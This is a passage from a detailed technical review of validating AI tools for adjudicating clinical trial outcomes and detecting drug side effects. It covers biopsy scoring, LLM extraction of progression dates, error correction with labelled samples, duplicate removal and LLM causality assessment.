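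Other committees agree less. According to *Good interobserver agreement was attainable on outcome adjudication*, three cardiologists reviewed 5,475 nonfatal events, and the kappa for each pair was between 0.75 and 0.80. The third cardiologist overruled between 4% and 10% of each reviewer's classifications.

Committees disagree much more with the hospital doctors who report events. Across the seven Novartis trials, with 46,691 patients, committees confirmed 88% to 99% of reported cardiovascular deaths but only 62% to 88% of reported heart failure admissions. In one of these trials, PARADIGM-HF, the committee rejected 32% of the reported admissions. Yet 36.4% of patients whose first admission was rejected later died, compared with 36.7% of those whose first admission was confirmed. Wandel and colleagues suggest that committees may reject real events because the paperwork is incomplete. A classifier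 trained on a committee's decisions may therefore learn to detect complete paperwork as well as heart failure.

Manual chart review has errors too. In *Extracting Clinical Features From Dictated Ambulatory Consult Notes*, an expert re-examined 138 points on which manual review and a language-processing tool gave different results. The expert judged the tool correct on 71, the manual review correct on 63, and neither correct on four.

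### AIM-NASH scores liver biopsies

In metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), formerly called NASH, fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Trials of MASH drugs often compare biopsies taken before and after treatment. Pathologists score fat from 0 to 3, inflammation from 0 to 3, ballooning (swollen, damaged cells) from 0 to 2, and scarring from 0 to 4.

AIM-NASH, from the Boston company PathAI, produces all four scores from scanned slides. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) accepts it for choosing participants and measuring outcomes in mid-stage and late-stage MASH trials. The opinion covers only the current locked version of the tool, which assists a single central pathologist, and the laboratory must use one model of scanner. A major change might require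 a new qualification. In December 2025, AIM-NASH became the first AI drug development tool qualified by the FDA (2025).

The software first uses neural networks trained on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists to classify every pixel as fat, inflammation, scarring or another feature. A second set of networks then converts the pattern of marked regions into scores. PathAI trained this second set on scores from ten pathologists, and the model estimated each pathologist's tendency to score high or low and left this out of its own scores.

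In one validation study, PathAI ran the tool without a pathologist on 607 biopsy samples from three trials. The reference was a panel of two experts, with a third to break ties. The kappas below count near misses as partial agreement. The agreement between sites comes from a subset of about 140 samples, which three laboratories scanned separately.

| Feature | Two pathologists gave the same score | Tool gave the same score at different sites | Individual pathologists against panel (κ) | Tool against panel (κ) |
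|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 70% | 86% | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Inflammation | 45% | 85% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Ballooning | 56% | 91% | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Scarring | 62% | 87% | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The tool was far more consistent than the pathologists on every feature, but it was clearly more accurate only on ballooning. A consistent tool can make the same mistake each time. EMA also asked for false positive and false negative rates, because kappa doesn't show whether one type of error is more common than the other.

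PathAI then tested the tool with a pathologist reviewing its scores. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance*, a 2025 review, reports that the study included more than 1,400 biopsies and 13,000 readings. Assisted readings were more accurate than unassisted ones for inflammation and ballooning, and not meaningfully worse for fat and scarring. The FDA is more cautious, stating that assisted readings agreed with the expert consensus about as closely as individual pathologists did.

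The pathologist has to check that the sample is usable, look for signs of other diseases, and accept or reject each of the four scores. But under the agreed workflow, a pathologist whose own score is within one point of the tool's must accept the tool's score. If the scores differ by two points, the slide goes to a second pathologist, and if the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's scores are final.

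This rule gives the pathologist little influence over ballooning, which has only three grades, because the pathologist can reject the tool's score only when the two disagree by the full range, 0 against 2. Trials commonly require a ballooning score of 0 for MASH to count as resolved, so a single point can decide whether the treatment is judged to have worked for a participant. If the tool's score is 0 and the pathologist would have given 1, the 0 stands. The FDA nevertheless describes pathologists as "fully responsible for final interpretation".

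EMA accepts the rule as a way to reduce individual inconsistency and notes that rejections have so far been negligibly few. It advises sponsors to check whether the drug's apparent effect changes when they use only the tool's scores for the rejected slides. That analysis wouldn't cover one-point disagreements, though PathAI's monitoring plan tracks how often they occur.

The pathologist can also display coloured overlays of the regions that the tool marked. These are better evidence than most heat maps because the second stage calculates the scores from the marked regions, but they don't show how it turned those regions into a grade. Three pathologists checked the overlays on 160 small areas of tissue per feature. By their ratings, the overlay marked enough of the ballooning in 87% of the areas that contained it, compared with at least 94% for the other features. The lower confidence limit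 had to be above 85% to pass, and for ballooning it was 83%. All three pathologists detected ballooning in only 55% of the areas where at least one of them did.

### Dating cancer progression from health records

Progression means a cancer has grown or spread. In a trial, radiologists usually measure tumours on scans taken at fixed intervals. Ordinary medical records contain scans taken at irregular times, and the judgement that the cancer has progressed is often in a doctor's note. Researchers also need the date of progression to calculate progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse.

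*Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) derives progression-free survival from patient records in several steps. An LLM extracts events from each document and quotes the shortest passage that supports each one. Written rules convert phrases such as "two weeks ago" into dates. Another LLM pass groups the drugs into successive courses of treatment. Software then ends progression-free survival at the next documented progression or the start of the next course of treatment, whichever comes first. A reviewer can check each quotation, but the final figure depends on several dates and on how the LLM grouped the drugs.

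Suppose a scan on 3 March shows new tumours in the liver, and on 17 March the oncologist writes that the cancer "has progressed". If the study dates progression from the scan, a tool that uses the date of the note adds two weeks to progression-free survival, even though it quotes the note accurately. Clinical Research News' *LLMs Transform Clinical Trial Data Analysis with Human-Level Accuracy* (2025) reports that earlier machine learning models had particular trouble picking the right date from the many in a chart.

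Flatiron Health, which compiles cancer records for research, had relied on human abstractors for more than a decade before it tested an LLM from Anthropic on 14 types of cancer. To account for human disagreement, the researchers had two people abstract the same charts independently, then scored both the LLM and one abstractor against the other abstractor. According to the company release carried by 1stOncology, the LLM's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were similar to the abstractor's. Medical Economics (2025) reports that the LLM and human abstraction also gave nearly identical estimates of progression-free survival.

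These results are encouraging, but an LLM and a human abstractor can get similar scores while making different kinds of error. Two abstractors may overlook different things more or less at random, while an LLM may misinterpret the same phrase in every chart. An average survival estimate can also look right because dates that are too early cancel out dates that are too late.

Flatiron's validation framework, VALID, addresses part of this problem. It compares each variable with expert abstraction, runs automatic checks for implausible or inconsistent data, and repeats whole analyses to see whether the LLM's data give the same result as human-abstracted data or an outside standard (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*). The automatic checks matter because a date that is wrong by a few days can put events out of order even when each variable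 scores well (Flatiron Health, *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?*). In the example above, a progression date of 31 March would look suspicious because the patient had already changed drugs, but the mistaken date of 17 March would pass the checks.

VALID also compares performance across demographic groups. A team comparing two cancer drugs would need to check performance for each drug as well, since an LLM could date progression later for one drug simply because doctors schedule scans differently. Performance may also differ between cancers, and *“I Know Where to Look,” But Does the LLM?* (2026) states that reliable extraction from cancer notes still requires extensive manual validation for each type.

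### Automated review of heart attacks, strokes and heart failure

Cunningham and colleagues trained a classifier on one health system's records and tested it on 4,060 admissions from a vaccine trial, where its sensitivity was 94% and its specificity 84%. At those rates it would count about 1,490 heart failure admissions, compared with the committee's 1,074. After the researchers retrained it on half of the trial's admissions, its agreement with the committee rose from 87% to 93%, close to the 94% agreement between committee reviewers.

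Later studies also measured whether automated review would have changed a trial's result. *Natural Language Processing to Adjudicate Heart Failure Hospitalizations in Global Clinical Trials* (Marti-Castellote, Reeder and colleagues, 2024) used DELIVER, a trial of the drug dapagliflozin in heart failure. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Adjudicate Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Clinical Trials* (Marti-Castellote, Badrouchi and colleagues, 2025) used PARADISE-MI, which compared two drugs after a heart attack. *Adaptive AI for Cardiovascular Event Adjudication* (Vemulapalli, Pena Guerra and colleagues, 2026) used EUCLID, which compared two drugs that prevent blood clots.

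| Trial | Tool alone, compared with the committee | Tool plus human review of uncertain cases | Hazard ratio from committee | Hazard ratio from tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DELIVER | Agreed on 83% of possible heart failure admissions | 91% agreement, with people reviewing 16% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| PARADISE-MI | Agreed on 86% of deaths, 76% of possible heart attacks and 84% of possible strokes | Not reported | 0.90 | 0.91 |
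| EUCLID | Correct on 86.4% of events and 99.4% of non-events | Correct on 95.6% of events and 99.6% of non-events, with people reviewing 30% | 1.02 | 0.98 |

The hazard ratios barely changed, but DELIVER is the most informative of the three trials because dapagliflozin reduced admissions and the tool reproduced almost the same effect. EUCLID found no difference between its drugs, and PARADISE-MI found no clear one. Those trials are weaker tests because equal errors in both groups can't shrink a difference that is already close to zero.

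Sending uncertain cases to people helps, provided that the tool's confidence reflects how accurate it is. In DELIVER, human review of 16% of cases would have removed almost half of the disagreements. The rest were all in cases that the tool had classified confidently, and made up about one in nine of those cases. In PARADISE-MI, an LLM classified each event, and a separate model trained on committee decisions rated the confidence of each classification. The second model rated 59% of the classifications as confident, but among these the LLM still disagreed with the committee on 11% of possible heart attacks.

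General-purpose LLMs have done worse than specialised tools in some comparisons. In EUCLID, GPT-4 correctly classified 76.3% of events, ten percentage points fewer than the specialised tool, which the researchers had adapted with only 20 suspected events for each outcome. In *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (2025), an LLM system extracted information about events with an F1 score of 0.82, but its accuracy was only 0.68 when it applied the committee's guidelines. Its developers also scored the quality of its written reasoning automatically, but a high score wouldn't make a wrong classification safe to use. But *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (2025) reports that a specialised LLM outperformed human reviewers on 1,046 summaries of follow-up calls, which are much shorter than hospital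 files.

In DELIVER, PARADISE-MI and EUCLID, the tools processed only events that somebody had already reported as suspicious, so the results don't show how well the tools would find unreported events. The evaluations were also retrospective, and Vemulapalli and colleagues call for prospective studies.

*AI in Clinical Development* (2026), Duke Clinical Research Institute's summary of an expert meeting, classes AI that directly affects endpoint decisions as high risk. It concludes that people can't review every output at scale and suggests sending them the uncertain ones. Reviewers would then miss the AI's confident mistakes unless they also checked some confident cases. *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol* provides a precedent for such checks. Its software classifies well-documented events, and its committee confirms at least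 10% of them.

### How errors change a trial's result

Suppose the heart failure trial has 2,000 participants in each arm, and the true risk of admission is 20% on placebo and 15% on the tablet. The tool has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98%. If p is the true risk, the tool will report

observed risk = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If an AI model detects 85% of patients who had the outcome and wrongly records it in 2% of those who didn't, a true rate of 20% on placebo is measured as 18.6% (0.85 × 20% + 0.02 × 80%). A true rate of 15% on the tablet is measured as 14.45%. These errors shrink the difference between the groups from 5 percentage points to 4.15.

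When the error rates are the same in both arms, the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.83 here. The relative reduction falls only slightly, from 25% to 22%, because false alarms shrink it but missing the same proportion of events in each arm does not. This helps explain how a tool can miss many events and still reproduce a hazard ratio.

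Unequal errors can move the result in either direction.

| | Placebo | Tablet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| Sensitivity 85% in both arms | 18.6% | 14.45% | 4.15 points |
| Sensitivity 75% on the tablet only | 18.6% | 12.95% | 5.65 points |
| Sensitivity 75% on placebo only | 16.6% | 14.45% | 2.15 points |

If sensitivity drops only in the tablet arm, the tablet will seem more effective than it is. With a true risk of 20% in both arms, a tablet with no effect would appear to reduce admissions by 2 percentage points.

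A drug can cause such a gap by changing what doctors measure or write down. Sacubitril, part of one of the treatments in PARADISE-MI, slows the breakdown of BNP, a hormone doctors measure to detect heart failure. A tool that relied heavily on BNP could therefore produce more false alarms among patients taking sacubitril. In the invented trial, the tablet might reduce the need for diuretics by drip, so a tool that looks for drips would miss more of the treated patients' admissions.

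Explanations of individual cases can't reveal this problem. With the lower sensitivity on the tablet, the tool misses 60 of 400 events (15%) on placebo and 75 of 300 (25%) on the tablet. For each missed event, it might correctly explain that the record mentions no drip. A physician reading one of these explanations might disagree with the classification, but couldn't tell from it that the tool misses a larger share of events on the tablet. Repeated mentions of drips might make a statistician suspicious, but to measure the gap, the statistician needs correct answers for a sample of participants from each arm.

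### Correcting the result with a labelled sample

Suppose physicians classify a random 400 participants from each arm, including people the tool didn't flag, without seeing the treatment or the tool's answer. On average, the samples would contain roughly these numbers:

| | Placebo | Tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with an event, according to physicians | 80 | 60 |
| Events the tool found | 68 (85%) | 45 (75%) |
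| Events the tool missed | 12 | 15 |
| False alarms | 6 | 7 |

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 that reverses the calculation above:

true risk = (observed risk + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the tablet arm this gives (0.1295 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.15, the correct answer. The formula requires the right sensitivity and specificity for each group. If the statistician used the placebo arm's sensitivity of 85% for both arms, the tablet's risk would come out as 13.2% and the difference as 6.8 points, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 5.65.

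The formula also magnifies random error when a tool is inaccurate. At the error rates of the I50 rule in Manchester, the denominator would be 0.36, so any random error in the observed risk would nearly triple. If the tool flags a smaller share of people than the assumed false alarm rate, the formula gives a negative risk, which is impossible.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes a more direct route:

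corrected risk = tool's rate among all participants + average of (physicians' answer − tool's answer) in the sample

An event counts as 1 and no event as 0. In the tablet arm, the tool missed 15 events and raised 7 false alarms among 400 people, so the correction is 8/400, or 2 percentage points, which raises the tool's estimate from 12.95% to 14.95%. In the placebo arm, the correction of 6/400 raises the estimate from 18.6% to 20.1%. The difference between the arms is now 5.15 percentage points, and it would be exactly 5 if the table didn't round false alarms to whole people. The same approach works for numerical outcomes, such as a biopsy score.

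The statistician doesn't have to know why the tool makes mistakes, so the tool can be a black box. But the sample must be random, or the statistician must weight it to account for how people were chosen. *A chart review process aided by natural language processing* (2025) concerns one such design, which selects charts in several waves to speed up validation. The developer also must not have trained the tool on the sampled records, because it would then appear more accurate than it is on the rest. Both corrections rely on the physicians' answers being correct. If the committee rejects real events because of poor paperwork, the corrected result will reproduce that bias.

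The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise. If physicians classified all 4,000 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 2.4 points on either side. With the tool and 800 physician-reviewed participants, it would extend about 3.6 points, still narrow enough to distinguish a 5-point benefit from zero. With the same 800 participants and no tool, it would extend about 5.3 points, and the trial would probably be inconclusive. The uncorrected tool gives the narrowest interval, about 2.3 points on either side, but that interval is centered on an incorrect estimate.

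A sample of this size may be too small to show that sensitivity differs between the arms. With 80 events in one sample and 60 in the other, a gap between 85% and 75% could easily be due to chance. Physicians would need to find about 250 events in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting that gap, and the whole tablet arm has only 300. A non-significant test result therefore doesn't justify assuming that the errors are equal. Correcting each arm with its own sample avoids that assumption.

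### Keeping the treatment hidden from tools and reviewers

A tool can undermine blinding if the record contains clues about the treatment. Dapagliflozin, for example, makes the kidneys pass sugar into the urine. Even if staff have removed the drug's name from the file, test results showing normal blood sugar and a lot of sugar in the urine reveal that the patient is probably taking it or a similar drug. In open-label trials, where doctors and patients know the treatment, the notes may name it on every page.

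The clue can affect the tool's classification directly. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on an earlier trial in which treated patients had fewer heart failure admissions. The classifier may learn to associate sugar in the urine with a lower chance of heart failure, and then require stronger evidence before it counts a treated patient's admission as heart failure. It would miss more events in the treated group and make the new trial appear to confirm the old one. An LLM could make a similar mistake because its training text includes published results about the drug.

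An explanation can also reveal the clue to a blinded physician. If the tool quotes "urine glucose strongly positive" or "study drug stopped because of thrush", a known side effect of dapagliflozin, the physician may guess the treatment and judge the admission differently. This can happen even when the tool's classification is correct. Exact quotations are especially likely to include such details.

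The simplest precaution is to give the tool the same redacted file that the committee receives. The sponsor can then remove or alter any remaining clues in a set of test records and count how many classifications change. Someone outside the committee can also try to guess each participant's treatment from the explanations alone. In a trial with two equal arms, guesses that are right much more than half the time suggest a leak, although a drug that changes patients' symptoms will also make the treatment easier to guess.

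Physicians can record their own decision before they see the tool's answer or explanation. An independent statistician who knows the treatment assignments can draw samples from each arm for the physicians to label and send them the files in mixed order, so that the tool's errors can be measured in both arms without the physicians learning which treatment each patient received.

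## Detecting possible drug side effects

Several AI tools can process a side effect report before a safety assessor opens it, each using the output of the earlier ones. One of the middle steps is a statistical screen, which uses a formula that anyone can check by hand. But its result may depend on whether an earlier tool, which is much harder to interpret, treated a handful of reports as duplicates.

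### The path of one report

Suppose the heart failure tablet is in its fourth year on the market. A nurse emails the manufacturer about a 67-year-old woman who developed acute pancreatitis, a sudden inflammation of the pancreas, three weeks after starting the tablet. She also takes azathioprine, an immune-suppressing drug known to cause pancreatitis. Her daughter reports the same episode to the regulator.

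*"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022) describes how the FDA and drug companies handle reports of possible side effects. A company must prepare a report once it can identify a patient, a reporter, a suspect product and an adverse reaction. Staff then determine whether the event is serious and whether the product's label already lists it. The file they send to the regulator has fixed fields and a free-text narrative, which often contains clinical details that the fields lack.

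| Step | What an AI tool can do | What an error could do to the woman's report |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copy the drugs, dates and event from the email into fixed fields | Azathioprine is missing from her drug list |
| Duplicate removal | Link the nurse's report to the daughter's | She counts twice, or the tool merges her with another patient |
| Coding | Match "inflamed pancreas" to a term in MedDRA, the standard dictionary of medical events | Her report counts as abdominal pain |
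| Triage | Put urgent reports first | Her report waits behind trivial ones |
| Statistical screening | Find drug and event pairs with more reports than expected | Nobody looks at pancreatitis |
| Causality assessment | Estimate how likely it is that the tablet caused the event | The output gives azathioprine no weight |
| Summary | Draft an overview of all the pancreatitis reports | The overview omits her case |

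Extraction accuracy varies by data field. In company research that Ball and Dal Pan reviewed, F1 scores ranged from 0.36 for finding the sentence that described the event to 0.91 for the reporter's occupation. Those tools predate current LLMs. In a later pilot that CIOMS describes, a drug company used GPT-4 to extract an average of 69 data points per case, and staff had to correct only 2.4 of them. The company estimated from the work of four experienced staff that this saved 20 minutes per case. It specified that a human check every extraction.

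People may stop checking all of a tool's output once it performs well. CIOMS also describes a translation tool, launched in 2021, whose vendor has human translators check every report. Fewer than 10% of its translations now need correcting, and the team is considering checking only samples, which would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

### How the reporting odds ratio works

The database now holds 1,000,000 reports. The tablet appears in 1,200 of them, and 12 of those list pancreatitis. Another 3,000 reports list pancreatitis with other drugs.

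| | Pancreatitis | No pancreatitis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tablet | 12 (a) | 1,188 (b) | 1,200 |
| Other drugs | 3,000 (c) | 995,800 (d) | 998,800 |

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares the odds that a report on the tablet names pancreatitis with the same odds for all other drugs:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (12 × 995,800) / (1,188 × 3,000) = 3.35

Its 95% confidence interval is

exp( ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) )

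which runs from 1.9 to 5.9. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from 1/a, because 12 is by far the smallest of the four counts. A common screening rule flags a pair when the lower limit is above 1, so this pair goes to an assessor.

The ratio doesn't measure a patient's risk, because the database doesn't count people who took the tablet without trouble. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, warn that users often misunderstand the purpose of such comparisons and draw wrong conclusions from them. A ratio near 1 doesn't prove that a drug is safe. Chhikara and Hammad (2025), in *Rethinking drug safety signal detection and causality assessment*, point out that people with poor access to health care may report fewer reactions, which can make a drug look safe for them. Their example is severe skin reactions that are linked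 to a gene variant and are much more common in East Asian patients. A database with few reports from these patients could easily miss the pattern.

Now suppose a tool removes some of the 12 reports as duplicates and leaves the other counts unchanged.

| Pancreatitis reports left | ROR | 95% interval | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.35 | 1.9 to 5.9 | Yes |
| 8 | 2.24 | 1.1 to 4.5 | Yes |
| 7 | 1.96 | 0.93 to 4.1 | No |

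Removing the fifth report takes the pair off the list. This prevents a false alarm if all five reports were duplicates, but it hides a possible side effect if they came from different women of similar age who took the same dose. The calculation is the same in both cases, so even an assessor who understands every term in the formula can't tell which has happened. She would have to open the five removed reports, and nothing on the screen prompts her to do that.

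As with missed events in a trial, evenly spread errors matter less than uneven ones. If the tool wrongly removed 10% of reports from all four cells, the ratio would stay the same. Errors concentrated in reports of one drug and one event would change the ratio. Such errors are plausible when patients with the same disease send in similar reports.

### Removing duplicates at the FDA

The FDA's adverse event database receives about 8,000 reports a day. According to CIOMS, the agency and an academic partner built a system that removes duplicates in four stages:

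1. A quick filter discards pairs of reports that have too little in common, for example in the patients' demographic data.
2. An algorithm compares each remaining pair, using both the fixed fields and the narrative, and calculates two scores for how similar they are.
3. The software links pairs above a set threshold into networks, then splits these into tightly connected groups that should each describe one case.
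4. It picks the most representative report in each group and marks the rest as duplicates.

A reviewer can understand each stage in outline but would struggle to work out why a particular report ended up in a group. The woman's report might end up in the same group as one it has little in common with, because both resemble a third report.

In early tests, the matching algorithm found 77% of known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports (with 95% precision) but only 13% among reports on biologics (with 100% precision). Later versions did better, with F1 scores above 0.9 in some evaluations. By 30 July 2025 the system had screened more than 30 million older reports.

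Human oversight depends on how the output is used. When assessors review a series of cases, they can open a group of duplicates and change which report represents it. CIOMS considers that this removes the risk for case reviews. For statistical screening, nobody can check the daily output, and CIOMS acknowledges that there is no solid quality assurance plan yet. The agency plans periodic audits. It also had a plan to use the results in its screening calculations, but nobody had yet studied how this would affect the signals it finds. Such a study matters because, as the pancreatitis example shows, an assessor reviews a group of duplicates only after something has drawn attention to the drug and event.

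### Why accuracy misleads when events are rare

Even when a database contains many duplicates, only a tiny share of the possible pairs of reports match. CIOMS gives the example of a million reports, 10% of which have a single duplicate. That makes 50,000 duplicate pairs among about 500 billion possible pairs, or one in 10 million. A tool that never flagged a duplicate would classify 99.99999% of pairs correctly.

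Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, identify two ways test sets make tools for such tasks look better than they are. One is an unrealistic balance between the two classes. Suppose a tool tested on 10,000 duplicate pairs and 10,000 other pairs finds 9,000 of the duplicates and wrongly flags one other pair. Its precision is 99.99%. If it processed every pair in the million-report database with the same error rates, it would find 45,000 duplicates and raise 50 million false alarms, a precision of under 0.1%. This helps explain why the FDA's system begins with a filter.

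The other is a shortage of difficult positive cases. Developers often collect known duplicates with a simple rule, such as the same birth date and drug, which finds mostly easy ones. Suppose 30,000 of the 50,000 duplicate pairs are easy and the tool finds 95% of them, but it finds only 40% of the 20,000 hard ones. Its recall would be 95% in a test on easy pairs, but 73% across all the pairs.

As in trial screening, staff can measure the tool's precision by checking what it flagged, but to measure recall they need duplicates that people found without it.

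Researchers at Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which maintains the World Health Organization's global database of side effect reports, measured the two separately. In *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2025), they set out to build a method that would perform consistently across countries. The journal version, *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (2026), gives these results:

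| | Precision | Recall across test sets |
|---|---|---|
| New method, vaccines | 92% | 80% to 85% |
| New method, medicines | 54% | 40% to 86% |
| Comparison method | 41% | 24% to 53% |

The new method is a clear improvement, but nearly half of the medicine pairs it flagged were not duplicates. At that precision, about two of the five pancreatitis reports the tool removed would be separate cases. Restoring those two would raise the ratio to 2.5 and its lower limit to 1.3, which would return the drug-pancreatitis pair to the assessor's list.

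Whether 54% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged pairs. Niklas Noren, the centre's head of research, says in the Drug Safety Matters interview *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1* that a missed duplicate mostly wastes an assessor's time, while removing an important report as a duplicate could delay a signal or hide it altogether. He has also seen reviewers grow numb to false alarms and miss real duplicates, so having people review every flagged pair doesn't fully solve the problem.

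The F1 score ignores this difference because it treats both errors as equally costly. Suppose a wrong removal is 20 times as costly as a missed duplicate, and a developer can choose between two thresholds for the 50,000 duplicate pairs:

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates found | 45,000 | 35,000 |
| Duplicates missed | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Wrong removals | 5,000 | 500 |
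| F1 score | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Total cost (missed + 20 × wrong removals) | 105,000 | 25,000 |

The lenient threshold has the better F1 score but more than four times the cost. The figure of 20 is invented, and a real organisation would have to debate what it should be. Choosing the threshold by F1 skips that debate and amounts to setting the figure at 1.

Noren and colleagues also recommend examining individual cases alongside the statistics. CIOMS gives the example of software that removes people's names from reports. Users will reasonably lose confidence in it if it misses a full name after "Mr", even if it performs well on average. Leaving in "AF" is more understandable, because even an expert may not know whether it is someone's initials or short for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. In a test of one LLM built to remove names, the only full name it missed was of Indian origin.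 One name can't establish a bias, but the developers had trouble ruling one out because the model's outputs couldn't be explained.

### Highlighted text and a model that learned the wrong lesson

FDA assessors use the Information Visualization Platform (InfoViP) to review reports of possible side effects. It combines data from the agency's database, product labels and the medical literature. Language-processing software highlights relevant passages in each narrative in different colours. A separate model identifies reports with enough information for a causality assessment and shows which features supported that classification.

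In the woman's report, the program might highlight the tablet's start date, the date of the pancreatitis and the blood test that confirmed it. An assessor could quickly see why the model rated the report usable, and could object if the "start date" was really the date of a repeat prescription. The highlights don't show whether the tablet caused the pancreatitis, because a complete report can still point strongly to azathioprine instead.

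Highlighting can also draw attention away from contrary evidence. If the software leaves azathioprine unmarked, a hurried assessor may skip it. CIOMS credits InfoViP with making review faster, and suggests that keeping the explanation with the human decision would help inspectors see why assessors accepted or rejected a case. However, CIOMS reports no test of whether assessors reach better conclusions with the highlights than without them, and a regulator would want that evidence before relying on the highlights.

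Explanations have more clearly helped developers. In an unpublished example from CIOMS, an AI triage system rated some serious cases as non-serious. Safety experts ran LIME and found that the model was relying on the drug's name. The missed cases all involved over-the-counter medicines, and the model had apparently learned that such medicines rarely cause serious harm. The developers could then choose another model, look for gaps in the training data or stop the model from using drug names.

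LIME worked well here partly because the experts already knew which cases the system had missed. A list of influential words is easier to interpret when someone has a specific failure to explain. If nobody had compared the system's ratings with human ones, a highlighted drug name might have seemed normal in a drug safety report.

### Two readable approaches to causality

Causality assessment means estimating how likely it is that the drug caused the event in a particular patient. For some reports, this estimate determines whether the company has to send them to regulators urgently. Experts mostly rely on overall judgement, and they often disagree.

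In one of CIOMS's use cases, a drug company worked with experienced safety physicians to write a decision tree that could produce a plain rationale, for example that the label lists the event and that its timing fits. The company then used the tree to design a Bayesian network, a model that links factors such as timing and medical history through probabilities. It trained the network on 50,000 past cases and tested it on 20,000 others. The network found 90% of the cases that medical experts had judged related to the drug, and 78% of the cases it marked as related matched the experts' judgment.

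A second network, whose structure the software learned from the data, performed worse than the one based on the physicians' tree. Expert knowledge therefore improved both performance and readability here, although CIOMS still considers the network hard to interpret. The company limited the work to cases collected through its own organised programmes, where it judged the risk to be lower. Physicians helped review the data and develop the model, and a safety expert would apparently still make the final assessment. The company's paper doesn't discuss quality management for routine use.

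Another use is dismissing false signals. Researchers compared side effect reports for galcanezumab, a migraine drug, with those for other migraine drugs. A decision tree identified medicines that patients were taking alongside it unusually often. If the label of one of those medicines already listed the suspected side effect, the researchers removed the reports that mentioned that medicine and recalculated the statistics. This dismissed 13% to 20% of signals, depending on the comparison drug. For the remaining signals, it cut the number of cases needing manual review by an estimated 15% to 26%.

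Medical experts checked the outputs by hand, and CIOMS emphasises that people still need to interpret them. The software didn't fully automate the search of product labels. The project was a proof of concept, so this human involvement was a condition of the study and is not yet a rule for a working system.

Applied to the tablet, this method might show that five of the 12 patients with pancreatitis were also taking azathioprine. Removing their reports would leave seven, and the signal would probably disappear, as it did when the tool removed five duplicates. This time an assessor could see which reports had been removed and why, so she could challenge the rule if she thought it was wrong. She might object, for example, that the tablet could raise azathioprine levels in the blood, in which case those five patients would be the most important in the series.

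### LLMs as causality assessors

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports*, Abate, Poncato and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT and Gemini 150 American reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) report in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* that the models had difficulty identifying which events the official product information already listed, and that their clinical reasoning was inconsistent.

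Later studies that Lopez and colleagues summarise used the Naranjo scale, which has ten scored questions. The total score classes a case as doubtful (0 or below), possible (1 to 4), probable (5 to 8) or definite (9 or more). LLMs specialised in medicine agreed with experts on the category in 63% of cases. In another study, changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much an LLM's output varies, raised agreement from 45% to 72%, so a company that reported only the model's name would have omitted a setting that affected the results.

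Lopez and colleagues built MARCA, a system that divides the work among four LLM agents. One searches the medical literature, one checks the drug's label, one classifies the event as an observable sign or a symptom only the patient can feel, and one writes an assessment of the case. The researchers tested it on 1,562 drug-event pairs from 215 FDA reports. The figures for chance agreement below come from the kappa formula.

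| | Agreement with experts | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the event follow the drug? | 96.8% | 94% | 0.49 |
| Could something else have caused it? | 85.4% | 80% | 0.27 |
| Is there objective evidence of the event? | 96.8% | 59% | 0.92 |
| Final category | 79.4% | 50% | 0.59 |

The first and third rows have the same agreement but very different kappas. Nearly all pairs had the same answer on timing, so agreement by chance alone would have been high. If the experts and MARCA gave the most common answer about equally often, a tool that always gave it would also have scored around 97%, above the 95% threshold the researchers and their industry partners had set for this question.

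MARCA's weakest result is on the question about other possible causes, which would bring up azathioprine in the woman's case. Its best result, on objective evidence, is less impressive than it looks. MARCA classifies the name of the event and doesn't look for a test result, so it could count "pancreatitis" as objective even if nobody had done a blood test.

A junior assessor read the MARCA agents' rationales and assigned the scores. The same person had also drafted the expert reference, which a senior expert then reviewed, so some of the agreement between the scores and the reference may come from one person's habits. The study tested a human and an AI working together, so its results don't show how MARCA would score cases alone.

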